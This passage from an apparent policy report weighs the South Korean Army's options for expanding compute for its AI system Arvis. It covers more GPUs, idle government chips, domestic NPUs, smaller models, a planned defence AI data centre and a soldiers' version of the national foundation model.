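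South Korea would take on an extra risk if it copied the American approach with American models. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that access to the leading models depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. It notes that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and considers it plausible that the companies will eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable models. If the Army moved its leave and supply systems to such a service, it could lose them because of a decision in Washington. A model already installed on a closed network would keep working, although the Army might not get the next version.

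### More chips

Buying more GPUs is the simplest remedy, and it would cost little relative to a defence budget. In June 2026, the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a project of about 2 trillion won to acquire and run some 10,000 of the latest GPUs (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). That is roughly 200 million won per chip. At that price, 16 more for Arvis would cost 3.2 billion won, less than 4 percent of the 90 billion won the Defence Ministry had for AI in 2026. A small order would probably cost more per chip, and the Army would also need electricity, cooling and people to run them.

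South Korea has many unused GPUs outside the military. According to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs that the government had allocated to companies, universities and other projects were in use in September 2026. About 4,870 were idle, or roughly 300 for every chip that runs Arvis, and all of them were newer than the Army's. Some may have been waiting for projects to start. They are in data centres outside the military's networks, so the Army could not simply connect to them remotely. Moving a few servers into a military building should be possible, but it would require an agreement between ministries.

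South Korean chips could also provide computing capacity. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*, reported that the government plans to run civil servants' AI assistants and agents on domestic NPUs (neural processing units, chips designed specifically for AI) and compare their performance and cost with those of GPUs. International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026) described a server from the telecoms company KT that combines a chip from the South Korean company Rebellions with KT's own language model. KT sells it to organisations whose rules require separate networks. Such a server would be a quick way for the Army to add capacity, but its engineers would have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips. The civil service comparison should show whether the benefits justify that work.

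### Smaller models

The Army can also get more from the chips it has by running a smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single A100 of either version, and eight A100s could run eight copies. If the search found the right passage, the smaller model would probably answer a soldier's question about which form to use for a damaged vehicle as well as a much larger one would.

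A small model is riskier to use as an agent because its errors compound over several steps. It would make sense to send simple questions to the small model and multi-step tasks to the large one. The Army could also run long jobs, such as checking a month of vehicle records, at night, when few soldiers are waiting for answers.

### Shared defence AI centres

The Defence Ministry wants to reduce duplication between its networks with a Defence AI Data Centre. 강 reported that the centre would pool GPUs from the services and agencies and assign computing power to each network according to demand, within the rules on security and separation. It would also store military data and have a secure area where companies could work with data that the military does not publish.

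The ministry has so far published only a draft specification for a planning study. The study, which the ministry expects to finish in the second half of 2027, will estimate demand, choose a site and work out the total cost. The ministry needs it to request a budget and place orders, so the full centre is unlikely to help Arvis before 2028. The ministry's upgrade of its AI platform for classified data will come sooner. The upgrade includes more GPUs, as 강 reported in July, but the platform has to serve many users besides the Army.

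There is no sign that any of the five new research hubs will run Arvis for soldiers. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the first hub opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 12 October. It works on robots for jobs such as clearing mines. The Daejeon hub, which specialises in agents, is the most relevant to Arvis 2.0 and might help the Army design and test an agent.

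Naver Cloud, the cloud business of South Korea's largest search company, wants to connect the military's central data centres to small ones at front-line bases, on ships and in mobile command posts, so that AI systems keep working when a connection fails. Lee (2026) reported in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* that it would also send engineers to work alongside its military customers. Local servers would suit the remote posts in the smart-unit plan, but they would divide the chips among more sites, and a server at a guard post with 30 soldiers would be idle most of the day. An army that relied on Naver for its model, data centres and engineers would also find it hard to change supplier.

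### A soldiers' version of the national model

Shim Seung-bae's proposal to give soldiers their own AI service in the first half of 2027 is the most ambitious alternative. It depends on a government-funded South Korean foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The model's third version should appear in early 2027, and Shim wants the military to start training it further on defence work immediately, 김 reported. Defence and AI companies would get a separate service over the internet.

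A domestic model would address the worry about American suppliers and would probably handle Korean better than many foreign open models. The schedule leaves at most a few months to train the model on military material, test it and install it. The model would also need many more GPUs than the 16 Arvis has. If 100,000 soldiers had access and one in 50 was waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, it would have to handle 2,000 conversations at once. At 190 conversations per server, the military would need 11 servers with 88 GPUs in total, and more if the national model were larger than the 70-billion-parameter one in the illustration.

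Shim did not want to wait for the Defence AI Data Centre and suggested using private data centres until it is ready. To do this, the military has to separate information that must stay on its own systems from information that a private cloud can process. Officials have begun sorting it, and Shim warned them against labelling everything secret. A blank leave form could safely go to a private cloud, but a list of who is on leave from a front-line unit probably could not. The paperwork that takes up most of a sergeant's time might therefore have to stay on the military's own chips.

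Shim also cited a target of updating military software at least every six months by 2030, and thought that AI now called for updates at least monthly. On the Army's current hardware, each new model would have to share the chips with the old one while the Army tested it. With two sets of eight GPUs, the Army could test on one and keep Arvis running on the other, but soldiers would have half the usual capacity until the test ended.
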